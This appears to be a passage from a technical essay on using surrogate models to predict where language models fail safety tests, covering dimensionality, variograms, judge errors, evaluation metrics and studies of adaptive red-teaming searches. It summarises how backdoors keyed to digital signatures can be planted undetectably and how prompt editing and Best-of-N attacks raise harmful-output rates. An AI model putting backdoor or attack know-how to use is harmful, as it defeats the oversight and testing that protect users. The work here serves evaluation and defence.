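The simplest alternative is nearest neighbours, which predicts the average result of the k closest tested prompts. With k = 1, it predicts 0.8 for D, the result of the closest test, B, even though B is three length scales away. The basic method doesn't indicate that the match is poor. But it handles a plateau with a sharp edge well, because its prediction can jump where the nearest neighbour changes. Balázs (2025), in *Near-optimal Delta-convex Estimation of Lipschitz Functions*, contrasts such methods with his own, which always gives a continuous prediction. He treats continuity as an advantage, but it may not be one for a landscape with real jumps.

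Boosted trees are sequences of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree splits the data with tests such as whether the indirectness rating is above 0.3, and predicts a constant for each combination of results. A border at a threshold on one feature takes only one split to represent, but a border that runs diagonally through hundreds of embedding coordinates takes many, so trees suit a short list of meaningful ratings better than a raw embedding. In their basic form they give no uncertainty estimate, so a tester who wants to use an acquisition rule has to produce that estimate separately, for instance by training several versions and measuring how much they disagree.

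A sparse interaction model assumes that only a few features matter, alone or in small combinations. If a tester describes each prompt by 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, but a model with one term per feature and one per pair has only 211 coefficients, including the constant. If most of those are zero, a few hundred tests may be enough to fit it. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) describes Gaussian processes built on the same idea, which add up functions of a few variables each. Needing so few tests depends on the assumption being right. If a failure occurs only when three features are present together, a model of pairs can only approximate it, and if the landscape resembles PARITY on all 20 features, no term for a single feature or pair helps predict failures.

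Computing time also limits the Gaussian process. With n tests, the formula requires inverting an n × n matrix, which takes about n³ operations, so ten times as many tests take a thousand times as long. Lee and colleagues reduce this time by fitting to a well-spread subset of their tests. For language models, fitting is usually less of a burden than running the tests, since every test needs a response and a judge.

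### How the data requirement grows with dimension

A grid of tests spaced 0.1 apart, each at the centre of its cell, takes about 100 tests in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. Coverage is still worse in ten dimensions, where an untested prompt can be up to 0.16 from the nearest test, compared with 0.07 in two.

A surrogate does not need a full grid, but for an arbitrary Lipschitz function it can't escape the same growth. Suppose we estimate the value at x by averaging all the tests within a radius r. The neighbours differ from x by up to Lr, where L is the Lipschitz constant, so a large r brings in error. Noise brings in error too, and averaging removes less of it when r is small, because the number of tests within the radius shrinks in proportion to r^d, where d is the dimension. At the best compromise, the root-mean-square error falls as

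n^(−1/(2+d)).

This is the minimax rate, the best that any method can guarantee for every function with a given Lipschitz constant. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) proves this limit and shows that nearest-neighbour regression nearly achieves it. Halving the error takes 2^(2+d) times as much data.

| Dimension d | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
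| 2 | 16 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times |
| 20 | about 4.2 million times |
| 40 | about 4.4 trillion times |

Stronger assumptions reduce the data needed. *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds* (2007) gives the general rate as n^(−p/(2p+d)), where p is the number of times the function can be differentiated. With p = 2 and ten dimensions, halving the error takes 128 times the data instead of 4,096. If the landscape is linear in its features, halving the error takes only four times the data in any dimension. Kpotufe's limit also depends on L, and the data needed for a fixed error grows as L^d. In ten dimensions, a feature map that halves the steepest slope without stretching the space therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of about 1,000. Choosing better features may save far more queries than improving the fitting method.

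### Which dimension counts

The number d in these formulas can be the intrinsic dimension of the data rather than the length of the embedding. If 4,096 coordinates always move together along a curve, the intrinsic dimension is one. Nearest neighbours adapts to it automatically, because the method uses only the distances between points. According to *Multiscale regression on unknown manifolds* (2021), kernel ridge regression also adapts to it, and its predictions have the same form as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process.

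Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, measured the intrinsic dimension of 10,000 Wikipedia passages under a range of embedding models. The models that take task instructions gave estimates from about 11 to 81, although some of their embeddings have 4,096 coordinates. This reduction isn't enough to make the general guarantee practical, because even at 11 dimensions, halving the error takes about 8,000 times the data. The estimates are also uncertain, since *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that they are sensitive to the choice of embedding and that different estimators capture different things.

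Prompts that are variations on one text may occupy a smaller space. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports experiments in which language models rewrote medical texts. With two of the models, the variations spanned between 4 and 32 dimensions out of 768, depending on the model and the temperature. In Kpotufe's result, the error at a given point depends on the dimension of the data around it, so predicting how a model will respond to another paraphrase of a tested request should take far less data than predicting its response to a request on a new topic.

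*Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-restricted Regression in Multidimensions* (2024) uses "effective dimension" in a second sense, to mean the number of coordinates a function depends on. For example, prompts may vary in a thousand ways, only three of which affect whether the model complies. Nearest neighbours does not benefit from this automatically, because the other 997 still count towards the distance. A Gaussian process can give each coordinate its own length scale, so that a coordinate with a very long length scale has almost no effect on the predictions, but it also needs data to learn which coordinates those are.

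There is some evidence that a few directions can be enough for simple labels. Tsukagoshi and Sasano trained simple classifiers on shortened embeddings for five tasks, including recognising toxic comments. With two of the embedding models, average performance hardly dropped when they kept only the first 8 of several thousand coordinates. Performance fell faster on tasks that require fine comparisons of meaning. The labels in the five tasks describe the text itself, but whether a particular model will answer a harmful request may depend on finer distinctions.

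High dimension also makes the surrogate harder to fit. The typical distance between random points in a unit cube grows with the square root of the dimension. With the bell-shaped kernel and a length scale of 0.5, two points at a typical distance have a correlation of about 0.5 in two dimensions and 0.0003 in 24. Hvarfner and colleagues found that, with these settings in 24 dimensions, even 5,000 evenly spread points are effectively independent under the surrogate. Each test therefore changes the surrogate's predictions only near the tested point, and predictions everywhere else return to the prior mean.

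They address this by expecting longer length scales as the dimension grows. With that change, ordinary Bayesian optimisation outperformed specialised methods on many real tasks, some with far more than the 20 dimensions that Frazier treats as a practical limit. But the change assumes that the function varies slowly. If failures are scattered, a longer length scale leads the surrogate to make wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

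A badly fitted surrogate can also predict nothing about a perfectly regular landscape. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that when fitting starts from too short a length scale, the signal that should correct it can vanish, so the length scale stays too short. If a surrogate can't predict a model's failures, that is therefore weak evidence that they are unpredictable, unless the tester has ruled out a bad fit.

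### Starting when failures are rare

All of this assumes that the tests include some failures. If one prompt in 1,000 fails, 500 random tests contain no failure about 61% of the time, since 0.999^500 = 0.61. A surrogate fitted to those results, which are all 0, predicts roughly 0 everywhere, and the acquisition rules can then only select the prompts farthest from the earlier tests. The tester needs 2,995 random tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure. From one failure, the tester can learn where to look next but not which features of the prompt matter.

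The same failure rate can also describe two different models: one where a single prompt in 1,000 always fails, and one where every prompt fails once in 1,000 responses. Sampling one response per prompt can't distinguish them. The first model may have a failure region worth learning. The second has a perfectly smooth landscape, but a surrogate is useless there because every prompt is equally risky.

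Graded harm scores help if they separate near misses from clearly harmless responses. Lee and colleagues used a classifier that scores every response between −1 and 1, so even harmless responses get different scores and the surrogate can learn from those differences. StrongREJECT scores can't separate a firm refusal from one that nearly gave way, since both get 0. Some versions of Lee and colleagues' method also include a rating of how offensive the prompt is, since scoring a prompt takes little compute compared with querying the model. This rating can help guide the search, but it can't replace observed failures when the harmfulness of a request doesn't reliably predict the harmfulness of the response.

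Testers can instead begin with prompts that cause failures more often, such as known attacks. At a failure rate of 10%, 500 tests should produce about 50 failures, enough for a surrogate to start learning. But what it learns may apply only to similar prompts, and not to the rare failures of ordinary use. ProEval builds the prior mean and kernel from the results of other models, which lets the search skip the cold start. This saves queries only if models tend to fail on the same prompts, so it assumes the fourth premise, that the pattern carries over to other models, before there is any evidence for the first three.

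### The cryptographic worst case

For some models, no feasible amount of testing will reveal their failures. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest developer could build a classifier of this kind. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The developer adds a hidden component that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the component sets the output. Otherwise, the model behaves normally.

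The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For certain simple networks, even an inspector who sees all the weights and the training data cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor. This stronger result depends on a different assumption, about the hardness of lattice problems.

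No efficient procedure can therefore query an arbitrary model from an untrusted developer and certify that it has no hidden failures. The queries would return only clean results, and a surrogate fitted to them would wrongly predict that there are none. A better acquisition rule or feature map would not help, because the proof covers every efficient strategy.

It provides much less evidence about a model that nobody has sabotaged. The planted failures are hard to find because someone designed them around a secret key, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. They are also so rare among normal inputs that users would almost never trigger one by accident, whereas people keep finding jailbreaks without any key. Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar distinction for classifiers, noting that potentially anyone can exploit naturally occurring weaknesses, but only someone with the key can exploit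 a backdoor.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the worst case further for an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise a secret trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too. A trigger that is too hard to learn cannot get into the model this way. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because their attacker tampers with the model itself or with the random numbers used in training.

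Kaneko tested the argument on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, and both stayed at chance when recovering the secret amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem. By analogy, if a model picked up a pattern from labelled examples, someone else should be able to learn it from a similar number. But most ordinary failures are side effects of training, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and a tester facing rare failures has few or none.

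## What evidence would show that failures are predictable

No feasible test can reveal a failure that someone has hidden with cryptography, so evidence about predictability has to come from failures that testers can observe. Even for those, "predictable" covers four claims of rising strength:

1. Failures cluster. Prompts close together in the feature space fail at more similar rates than prompts far apart.
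2. A surrogate ranks untested prompts better than chance, so those near the top of its list fail more often.
3. The surrogate's probabilities are calibrated. If it gives a group of prompts a 30% chance of failing, about 30% of them fail.
4. The surrogate works on kinds of prompt absent from its training data, such as a new topic or a new attack family (a group of adversarial prompts that share one technique).

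A tester deciding what to test next needs only a good ranking. An auditor estimating how many failures remain needs calibrated probabilities, and anyone trying to anticipate unseen failures needs a surrogate that works on new kinds of prompt.

Evidence for a weaker claim, such as that a score ranks prompts well, doesn't establish a stronger one, such as that its probabilities are accurate. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, trained a score to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it to a different public collection of prompts. The score still ranked the prompts fairly well, but its probabilities were off by about 37 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 on the original test set.

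### Measuring clustering with a variogram

The direct way to check for clustering is to compare pairs of tested prompts using a variogram. This plot groups pairs that are about the same distance apart and shows, for each distance, the average squared difference between the two prompts' observed failure rates. Some definitions halve this average. Mining geologists use the same plot for the gold content of rock samples.

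The table gives the variogram for three invented landscapes. In each, failure probabilities have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and testers sample five responses per prompt. In the smooth landscape, correlation follows the bell-shaped curve with a length scale of 1. In the patchy one, each patch has its own failure probability, and a straight line crosses a border between patches once per unit of distance on average. In the scattered one, a prompt's failure probability is unrelated to its neighbours'.

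| Distance between prompts | Smooth | Patchy | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The smooth and patchy curves start at a noise floor of 0.03 instead of 0 because five responses give only a rough estimate of each failure rate. Even two prompts with the same failure probability usually get different estimates. The plateau at 0.21 is the average for unrelated prompts. With the bell-shaped curve, the variogram completes 39% of its climb from floor to plateau at one length scale. Here that is a height of 0.10, which the smooth landscape reaches at a distance of 1, so its length scale is 1.

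The curve for a patchy function rises faster at first because the chance that a border separates two prompts grows in proportion to their distance, whereas a smooth function barely changes over very short distances. A steep initial rise therefore suggests plateaus with sharp edges.

A flat variogram means that distance doesn't help with prediction, but it can have two causes. If every prompt fails exactly 20% of the time, all the differences are sampling noise and the line is flat at 0.06. In the scattered landscape, the failure rates themselves also differ between prompts, and the line is flat at 0.21. Sampling 100 responses per prompt would lower the first line almost to zero but the second only to 0.18. The remaining variation is real, but this feature map can't predict it, at least at the distances tested. Patches smaller than the gap between the closest tested prompts would also produce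 a flat line.

With text embeddings, the variogram is hardest to measure at short distances, because few pairs of prompts lie close together and many of those are paraphrases of one request. To check whether an apparent pattern is real, a tester can shuffle the observed rates among the prompts many times and recompute the variogram each time. If the unshuffled short-distance average is lower than nearly all the shuffled ones, failures cluster. The prompts should all be harmful requests, because harmless prompts lie close together and never fail, which would produce clustering unrelated to where the model's refusals fail.

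*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which measures mistakes on ordinary tasks and not harmful responses, shows why the concentration of failures should be compared with chance. Its prompts come in families of four similar ones. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt received 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures fell on a random prompt in the family. Within a single model, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others. For the 12 best models, 61 to 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one failing prompt.

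### The noise ceiling

Even a surrogate that predicted every failure probability exactly could not reproduce the observed rates. With five responses and a failure probability of 0.1, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 5), or about 0.13, which is larger than the probability. The observed rate is 0 in 59% of cases and at least 0.2 in the rest, so the correct prediction of 0.1 always differs from it by at least 0.1.

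The noise ceiling is the best score a surrogate can achieve. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of test results into variance between questions and variance between repeated answers to the same question. Only the variance between questions is predictable from the prompt, and sampling more responses leaves it unchanged while reducing the variance between answers. In the variogram example, the variance between prompts is 0.09 and the sampling variance with five responses is 0.014, so a perfect surrogate would explain 0.09 / 0.104, or 87%, of the variance in observed rates. With one response per prompt, it would explain 56%.

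The ceiling is much lower when failures are rare. If failure probabilities average 1% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, even a perfect surrogate explains only 17% of the variance at five responses per prompt. A surrogate that explains 15% therefore captures nearly all the explainable variance in this setting, though 15% would be a poor result in the earlier example.

For one of the models in Larsen's data, a single response matched the majority verdict over 20 responses 92.5% of the time, so a surrogate that predicted every majority verdict correctly would still score only 92.5% against single responses. A rule that always predicts refusal would score about 80%, so the scores of useful surrogates on that test could differ only within the range between these two figures.

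Wang also warns that repeating an evaluation on the same questions measures only the noise from sampling the model's answers. The error bars on a surrogate's score should therefore also include the variation due to the choice of prompts, which testers can estimate by resampling the prompts.

### Errors of the judge

The ceiling falls further if the goal is to predict real harm and the judge makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) puts the earlier formula for the measured failure rate in the form

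FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

If the judge catches 80% of real failures (TPR = 0.8) and wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses (FPR = 0.1), plateaus with true failure rates of 0% and 100% appear to have rates of 10% and 80%, and every slope in the landscape shrinks to 70% of its true size. In the variogram example, the share of variance that a perfect surrogate could explain drops from 87% to 61%. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate everywhere, which several recent studies contradict.

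In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the same responses and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha for whether a response was safe was 0.60 for violence and other overt harms. It was −0.04 for automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, even though pairs of judges gave the same answer 74% of the time. Raw agreement is misleading when one label dominates, since two judges that each call 90% of responses safe at random will agree 82% of the time.

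*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results for responses to attacks. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and confirmed only 1,437 (22%). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were only slightly more accurate than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. Averaging their scores didn't help much, because the judges tended to misjudge the same responses. The sample excludes every response the first judge rated safe, including plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so these figures describe disputed cases rather than typical ones.

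Other studies find much better agreement. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a judge's safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched those of native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Marathi with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 (kappa is another measure corrected for chance). *Chain of Risk* (2026) found on 80 examples that language-model judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports 80% agreement between its judge and a human. But *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, found that two recent judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart for the same models.

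The most likely explanation is that the studies checked different kinds of responses. Judges seem fairly reliable on clear cases but much less reliable on the odd, half-compliant text that attacks often produce. Agreement measured on one set of responses is therefore weak evidence that the judge is reliable in a study that uses a different set.

Testers can correct an average if they know the judge's error rates. The formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) amounts to subtracting the FPR from the measured rate and dividing by TPR − FPR. With the rates above, a measured 24% becomes (0.24 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 20%. For a judge near chance, with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.50, the divisor is 0.05, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected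 estimates can become unstable when people have labelled only a few responses to calibrate the judge.

Correcting a whole landscape is harder because it requires separate error rates for each region. People can partly check whether the surrogate has learned the judge's errors by labelling random samples of responses from the regions that the surrogate rates as risky and from those it rates as safe.

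### Scoring a ranking and its probabilities

Suppose a surrogate sorts 1,000 untested prompts into four groups by predicted risk, and later testing finds that 100 of them fail.

| Group | Prompts | Predicted failure rate | Failures found | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 100 | 60% | 40 | 40% |
| High | 200 | 30% | 30 | 15% |
| Medium | 300 | 10% | 20 | 6.7% |
| Low | 400 | 2% | 10 | 2.5% |

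Lift is the failure rate among selected prompts divided by the rate under random selection. If the tester can test only 100 prompts and picks the highest-risk group, the lift is 40% / 10% = 4. Recall is the share of all failures that this test finds, here 40 out of 100. Recall equals lift times the fraction of prompts tested, so either can be calculated from the other. The maximum lift depends on how common failures are. Lift can't exceed 10 when 10% of prompts fail, or 2.5 when 40% do, so comparing lifts between studies with different failure rates can mislead.

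AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the whole ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing prompt ranks above a randomly chosen non-failing one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In the example, AUROC is 0.78. Lift is more useful to a tester with a small budget, because AUROC gives no special weight to the top of the list.

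Calibration compares the two columns of rates. The surrogate predicts 158 failures in total when there are 100, mostly because it overestimates the risk in the top two groups. Weighting each row's gap by its number of prompts gives an average calibration error of 6.2 percentage points. Halving every prediction would change this error but not the lift, recall or AUROC. A surrogate that predicts 10% for every prompt has no calibration error but cannot rank prompts by risk, so calibration is of little use without a ranking score.

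Testers can often repair calibration by using a labelled sample to adjust the probabilities, but the adjustment may not work on other kinds of data. Luo and colleagues' adjustment cut their score's calibration error from 4.5 to 0.9 points on the original kind of data, but raised it from 4.1 to 17.1 points on prompts translated out of English and back.

### Baselines and shuffled labels

A surrogate can beat chance for uninteresting reasons, so its score should be compared with those of simple rules. The most important of these uses one feature, such as how offensive or harmful the prompt is. Such a rule can be informative in an unexpected direction. Luo and colleagues wrapped 100 harmful requests in jailbreak text, and 27 of them drew a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B. Their harmfulness score separated harmful requests from harmless ones well, but its AUROC for predicting which of the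 100 would succeed was 0.22, because the successful attacks mostly scored as less harmful than the unsuccessful ones.

An AUROC of 0.22 becomes 0.78 if we reverse the ranking. A surrogate that scored 0.75 on these prompts might look impressive, but it would do worse than harmfulness alone, read backwards. The baseline should therefore learn its direction from the training data. When Luo and colleagues trained a predictor on the attacks' actual outcomes, it reached 0.93, clearly better than the reversed rule. (Its features came from inside the model, which an outside tester usually can't see, and 27 successes are a small sample.)

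Other simple rules include the prompt's length, the words it contains and the average failure rate for its topic. In Larsen's data, a rule that only recognised requests for copyrighted text would pick out many of the prompts that one model answers. Nearest neighbours should be included too, because if it beats chance, that is direct evidence that similar prompts fail at similar rates. The added complexity of a more elaborate surrogate helps only if it predicts failures better than nearest neighbours does.

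A tester can check the procedure itself by shuffling the observed results among the prompts, refitting the surrogate and scoring it again. The AUROC should average about 0.5, and Luo and colleagues got 0.497. A much higher value means that information about the test results has leaked into the training. Shuffling only within topics gives a stricter comparison, because the shuffled data keep each topic's failure rate. If the surrogate scores no better on the real data than on these shuffled data, it has learned only which topics are risky.

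### Keeping paraphrases out of the test set

Testers usually hold back some of their prompts to score the surrogate on. If they choose these at random from a set full of paraphrases, most will have a near-copy in the training data, and the surrogate can score well by matching each test prompt to its near-copy.

Even a little leakage between training and test data can make a classifier seem better at recognising new attacks than it is. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured this effect for a related task, recognising malicious prompts. With a random split, the classifier was right 100% of the time, but 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When three types of attack were left out of the training data, accuracy was 75.5%, while labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66%. Adding just 24 examples of two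 of the missing types to the training data raised the score on one subset of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%.

Removing near-copies may not be enough. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 public datasets. One model's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Many of the datasets were wholly malicious or wholly harmless, so recognising a prompt's source was often enough to label it, and a separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. A surrogate for failures could use the same shortcut if one benchmark's prompts cause failures much more often than another's.

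What a good score shows depends on how testers split the data into training and test sets. With a random split, it shows at most that the surrogate can predict the results of rewordings of prompts it has already seen. To show that it can predict results for new requests, testers must keep every version of a request, and preferably every prompt on its topic, on the same side of the split. To show that it can predict results for new attacks, they must hold out whole attack families. On this harder test, the AUROC of Luo and colleagues' outcome predictor fell from 0.93 to 0.875.

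### Why a successful search is not a measurement

Many red-teaming studies report how many failures an adaptive search found. This count is useful for fixing the model, but it provides little evidence about how failures are distributed across prompts, because the search returns to places where it has succeeded. On the earlier grid with one 4 × 4 block of failures, 16% of all prompts fail, but 75% of the prompts beside a known failure fail. A tester who finds the block and explores around it will record a failure rate far above 16%. The variogram also becomes less reliable, since most of the close pairs come from the few areas that the search explored heavily.

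Maps of the worst result in each area have a related problem. Munshi and colleagues built theirs with MAP-Elites, a search method that divides the feature space into cells and keeps the highest-scoring prompt it finds in each. If every prompt had the same 10% chance of causing a failure, a cell would have a 10% chance of showing one after a single attempt and an 88% chance after 20. The map could therefore show a large, solid failure region only because the search made more attempts there.

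Searching for failures also turns up harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags. If a judge flags 1% of harmless responses, 100 attempts on a prompt that never elicits a harmful response have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect with Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. On one model, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

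Testers can still learn about the landscape from a search if they choose some prompts at random and record each prompt's probability of selection. They can then weight each result by the inverse of that probability, so that a prompt with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts ten times as much as one with a 1 in 2 chance. This weighting can't account for prompts that had no chance of selection, which is most of them when an acquisition rule always takes the top candidate. It is simpler to train the surrogate on whatever the search found and score it on prompts drawn at random from the population whose failures it is meant to predict.

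## Tests of surrogates on language models

Researchers have tried surrogates on offensive replies from an early chatbot, reasoning errors by recent commercial models, and harmful responses from two small open models. In all three cases, the models failed more often on prompts picked with a surrogate than on random ones, usually two to four times as often. How much we can learn about the models from this depends on whether a simpler rule would have found the same failures, and on how many failures the surrogate missed.

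### Offensive prompts and offensive replies

Lee and colleagues ran their main comparison in 2023 on BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with about 3 billion parameters. It predates the refusal training of current models, so a failure is an offensive reply rather than help with a harmful request. They assembled pools of prompts, some taken from dialogue datasets and some written by language models, and allowed each method 20,000 queries per pool. They used a Gaussian process on sentence embeddings as the surrogate and chose its queries by Bayesian optimisation.

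They compared the surrogate with random choice and with a rule that ignores the chatbot's replies. Under this rule, a classifier rates how offensive each prompt in the pool is, and the tester sends the 20,000 most offensive. The table gives the share of queries that produced a failure.

| Pool and size | Random | Surrogate | Most offensive prompts | Surrogate plus offensiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
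| Written by Bloom, 1 million | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Written by OPT-66B, 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2, 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues, 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue, 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

The surrogate beat random choice on every pool, with a lift of almost 13 on the Bloom pool. It beat the offensiveness rule on two pools and lost to it on three, by a wide margin on the OPT-66B pool. The results on two chatbots built on GPT-3.5 were similar. On one of them, with 5,000 queries, the success rate was 10.7% for random choice, 40.4% for the surrogate, 40.8% for the offensiveness rule and 52.5% for the combination.

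Some of the low percentages are close to the best possible, because a small pool can run out of failures. If 2.8% of the 63,000 Empathetic Dialogues prompts fail, the pool contains about 1,760 failures, and a perfect search would succeed on only 8.8% of its 20,000 queries. The surrogate succeeded on 7.0%, so it therefore found roughly 80% of the failures by querying a third of the prompts. On the Bloom pool, it found about a quarter of the failures by querying 2% of the prompts. The OPT-66B pool contains about 21,000 failures. The surrogate found 11% of them, and the combined version found half.

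The OPT-66B result suggests that much of what made these failures predictable was in the prompts rather than the chatbot, which may just have answered offensive prompts with offensive replies. A prompt's offensiveness had a correlation of 0.46 with its harm score on this pool, compared with 0.24 on the Bloom pool. Lee and colleagues report this correlation for four pools. The surrogate beat the offensiveness rule on the two pools where the correlation was lowest and lost on the two where it was highest. The judge probably strengthens the correlation, because it scores the prompt and reply as one text, so an offensive prompt could raise the score even if the reply is mild.

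It is more puzzling that the surrogate didn't learn this on its own, since text embeddings carry enough information to recognise toxic comments. The penalty for repetitive wording may be part of the reason. Lee and colleagues adjust it during the search to keep the failures varied, and the failures the plain surrogate found on this pool overlapped less in wording than those of the combined version (44.3 against 51.0 on their overlap score). The penalty may have steered the search away from a large group of similar offensive prompts. If so, the quality of the predictions explains only part of the gap between 11.4% and 52.5%.

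The offensiveness of prompts does not fully explain the combined surrogate's success. When Lee and colleagues removed every prompt that the classifier rated as offensive, the surrogate's choices from the Bloom pool succeeded 6.4% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the most offensive of the remaining prompts and 0.6% for random choice. On ConvAI2, the surrogate and the selection by offensiveness tied at 3.4%.

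In a second test, Lee and colleagues had GPT-3 continue sentence openings from a public toxicity benchmark, with 10,000 queries per method. GPT-3 produced toxic text 34.1% of the time when the openings were chosen at random, 24.0% when the most offensive ones were chosen, 50.6% when the surrogate chose them, and 59.1% with the combined version. The 24.0% may understate how well offensiveness alone can predict toxic text, because the fixed rule could not switch to favouring less offensive openings. But the surrogate clearly learned something that this rule missed.

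Editing the prompts had a larger effect than choosing among them. In one version, a second Gaussian process chose words to replace in each selected prompt, and the success rate on ConvAI2 rose from 4.3% to 44.0%. With offensive prompts excluded both before and after editing, the success rate was still 21.2%. Changing a few words can therefore produce many failures from a pool that contains few, and a surrogate that only selects prompts from the pool would miss them.

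All this is decent evidence that a surrogate can rank prompts better than chance, and sometimes better than the obvious one-feature rule. It doesn't show whether the surrogate's predicted probabilities are calibrated, since Lee and colleagues compare only success rates. They also leave out nearest neighbours, so we can't tell whether the Gaussian process was worth the extra complexity. Near-copies in the pools written by language models may also have raised the surrogate's success rates, although the wording penalty limits this.

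### A prior built from other models

Lee and colleagues' surrogate starts from scratch on each model. Huang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed ProEval (April 2026) to start from other models' results, on the assumption that models tend to fail on the same questions.

Suppose four older models have answered the same benchmark, where a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one scores 0. On questions A and B the models score 1, 1, 0, 0, and on question C they score 0, 0, 1, 1. The prior mean for each question is its average score, here 0.5. The kernel value for two questions is the covariance of their scores, which is 0.33 for A and B and −0.33 for A and C. A new model then gets A wrong. With a noise variance of 0.1, the usual Gaussian process formulas raise the prediction for B from 0.5 to 0.88 and lower the one for C to 0.12.

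A and B count as similar only because the same models fail on both, though they may share no words or subject. This way of measuring similarity abandons the second premise, that a feature map can compute similarity from the prompt, and it cannot be applied to a prompt that no model has answered. For such prompts, ProEval uses text embeddings, either unchanged or passed through a small network that Huang and colleagues tune on past results.

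Other models' scores were much better features than embeddings for estimating a model's average error. Huang and colleagues estimated this error for Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine datasets, using 1% of the questions in each (about 7 to 20). Score features gave a closer estimate than random sampling on all nine datasets, tuned embeddings on four and raw embeddings on two. Luck seems to affect the results a lot with so few questions, because raw embeddings beat random sampling on six datasets when the surrogate had no results from other models to start from.

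The record of which models had failed on a question was therefore more informative than the question's text, at least as these embeddings represent it. Better embeddings may narrow the gap. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated reasoning steps, the error of the estimate fell from 0.090 with the weakest of four embedding models to 0.043 with the best.

Four of the nine datasets concern safety. In these, the model labels an existing comment, conversation or image as harmful or not, and a disagreement with human raters counts as an error. None of the four datasets measures whether the model itself produces something harmful.

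### Finding wrong answers

Huang and colleagues used only embeddings to find individual failures. When a surrogate using raw embeddings chose 100 questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model got 48.0% wrong on StrategyQA, compared with 17.3% for random questions (a lift of 2.8). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got 30.0% wrong, compared with 7.0% (a lift of 4.3). Tuning the embeddings on past results didn't help (46.0% and 28.0%). The failures that the surrogate found were also more alike than those from random sampling, as we would expect if failures cluster and the search keeps returning to the clusters.

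Huang and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro write new questions. In the simplest version, it received no guidance. In others, it saw examples from the pool and had to write something harder. In the most elaborate version, it also had to move the difficulty to a topic that the search had selected. The table shows the share of the new questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong. Where a surrogate chose the examples, it used raw embeddings.

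| Guidance for the question writer | StrategyQA style | GSM8K style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| Examples chosen by the surrogate | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| Examples chosen by the surrogate, plus a topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

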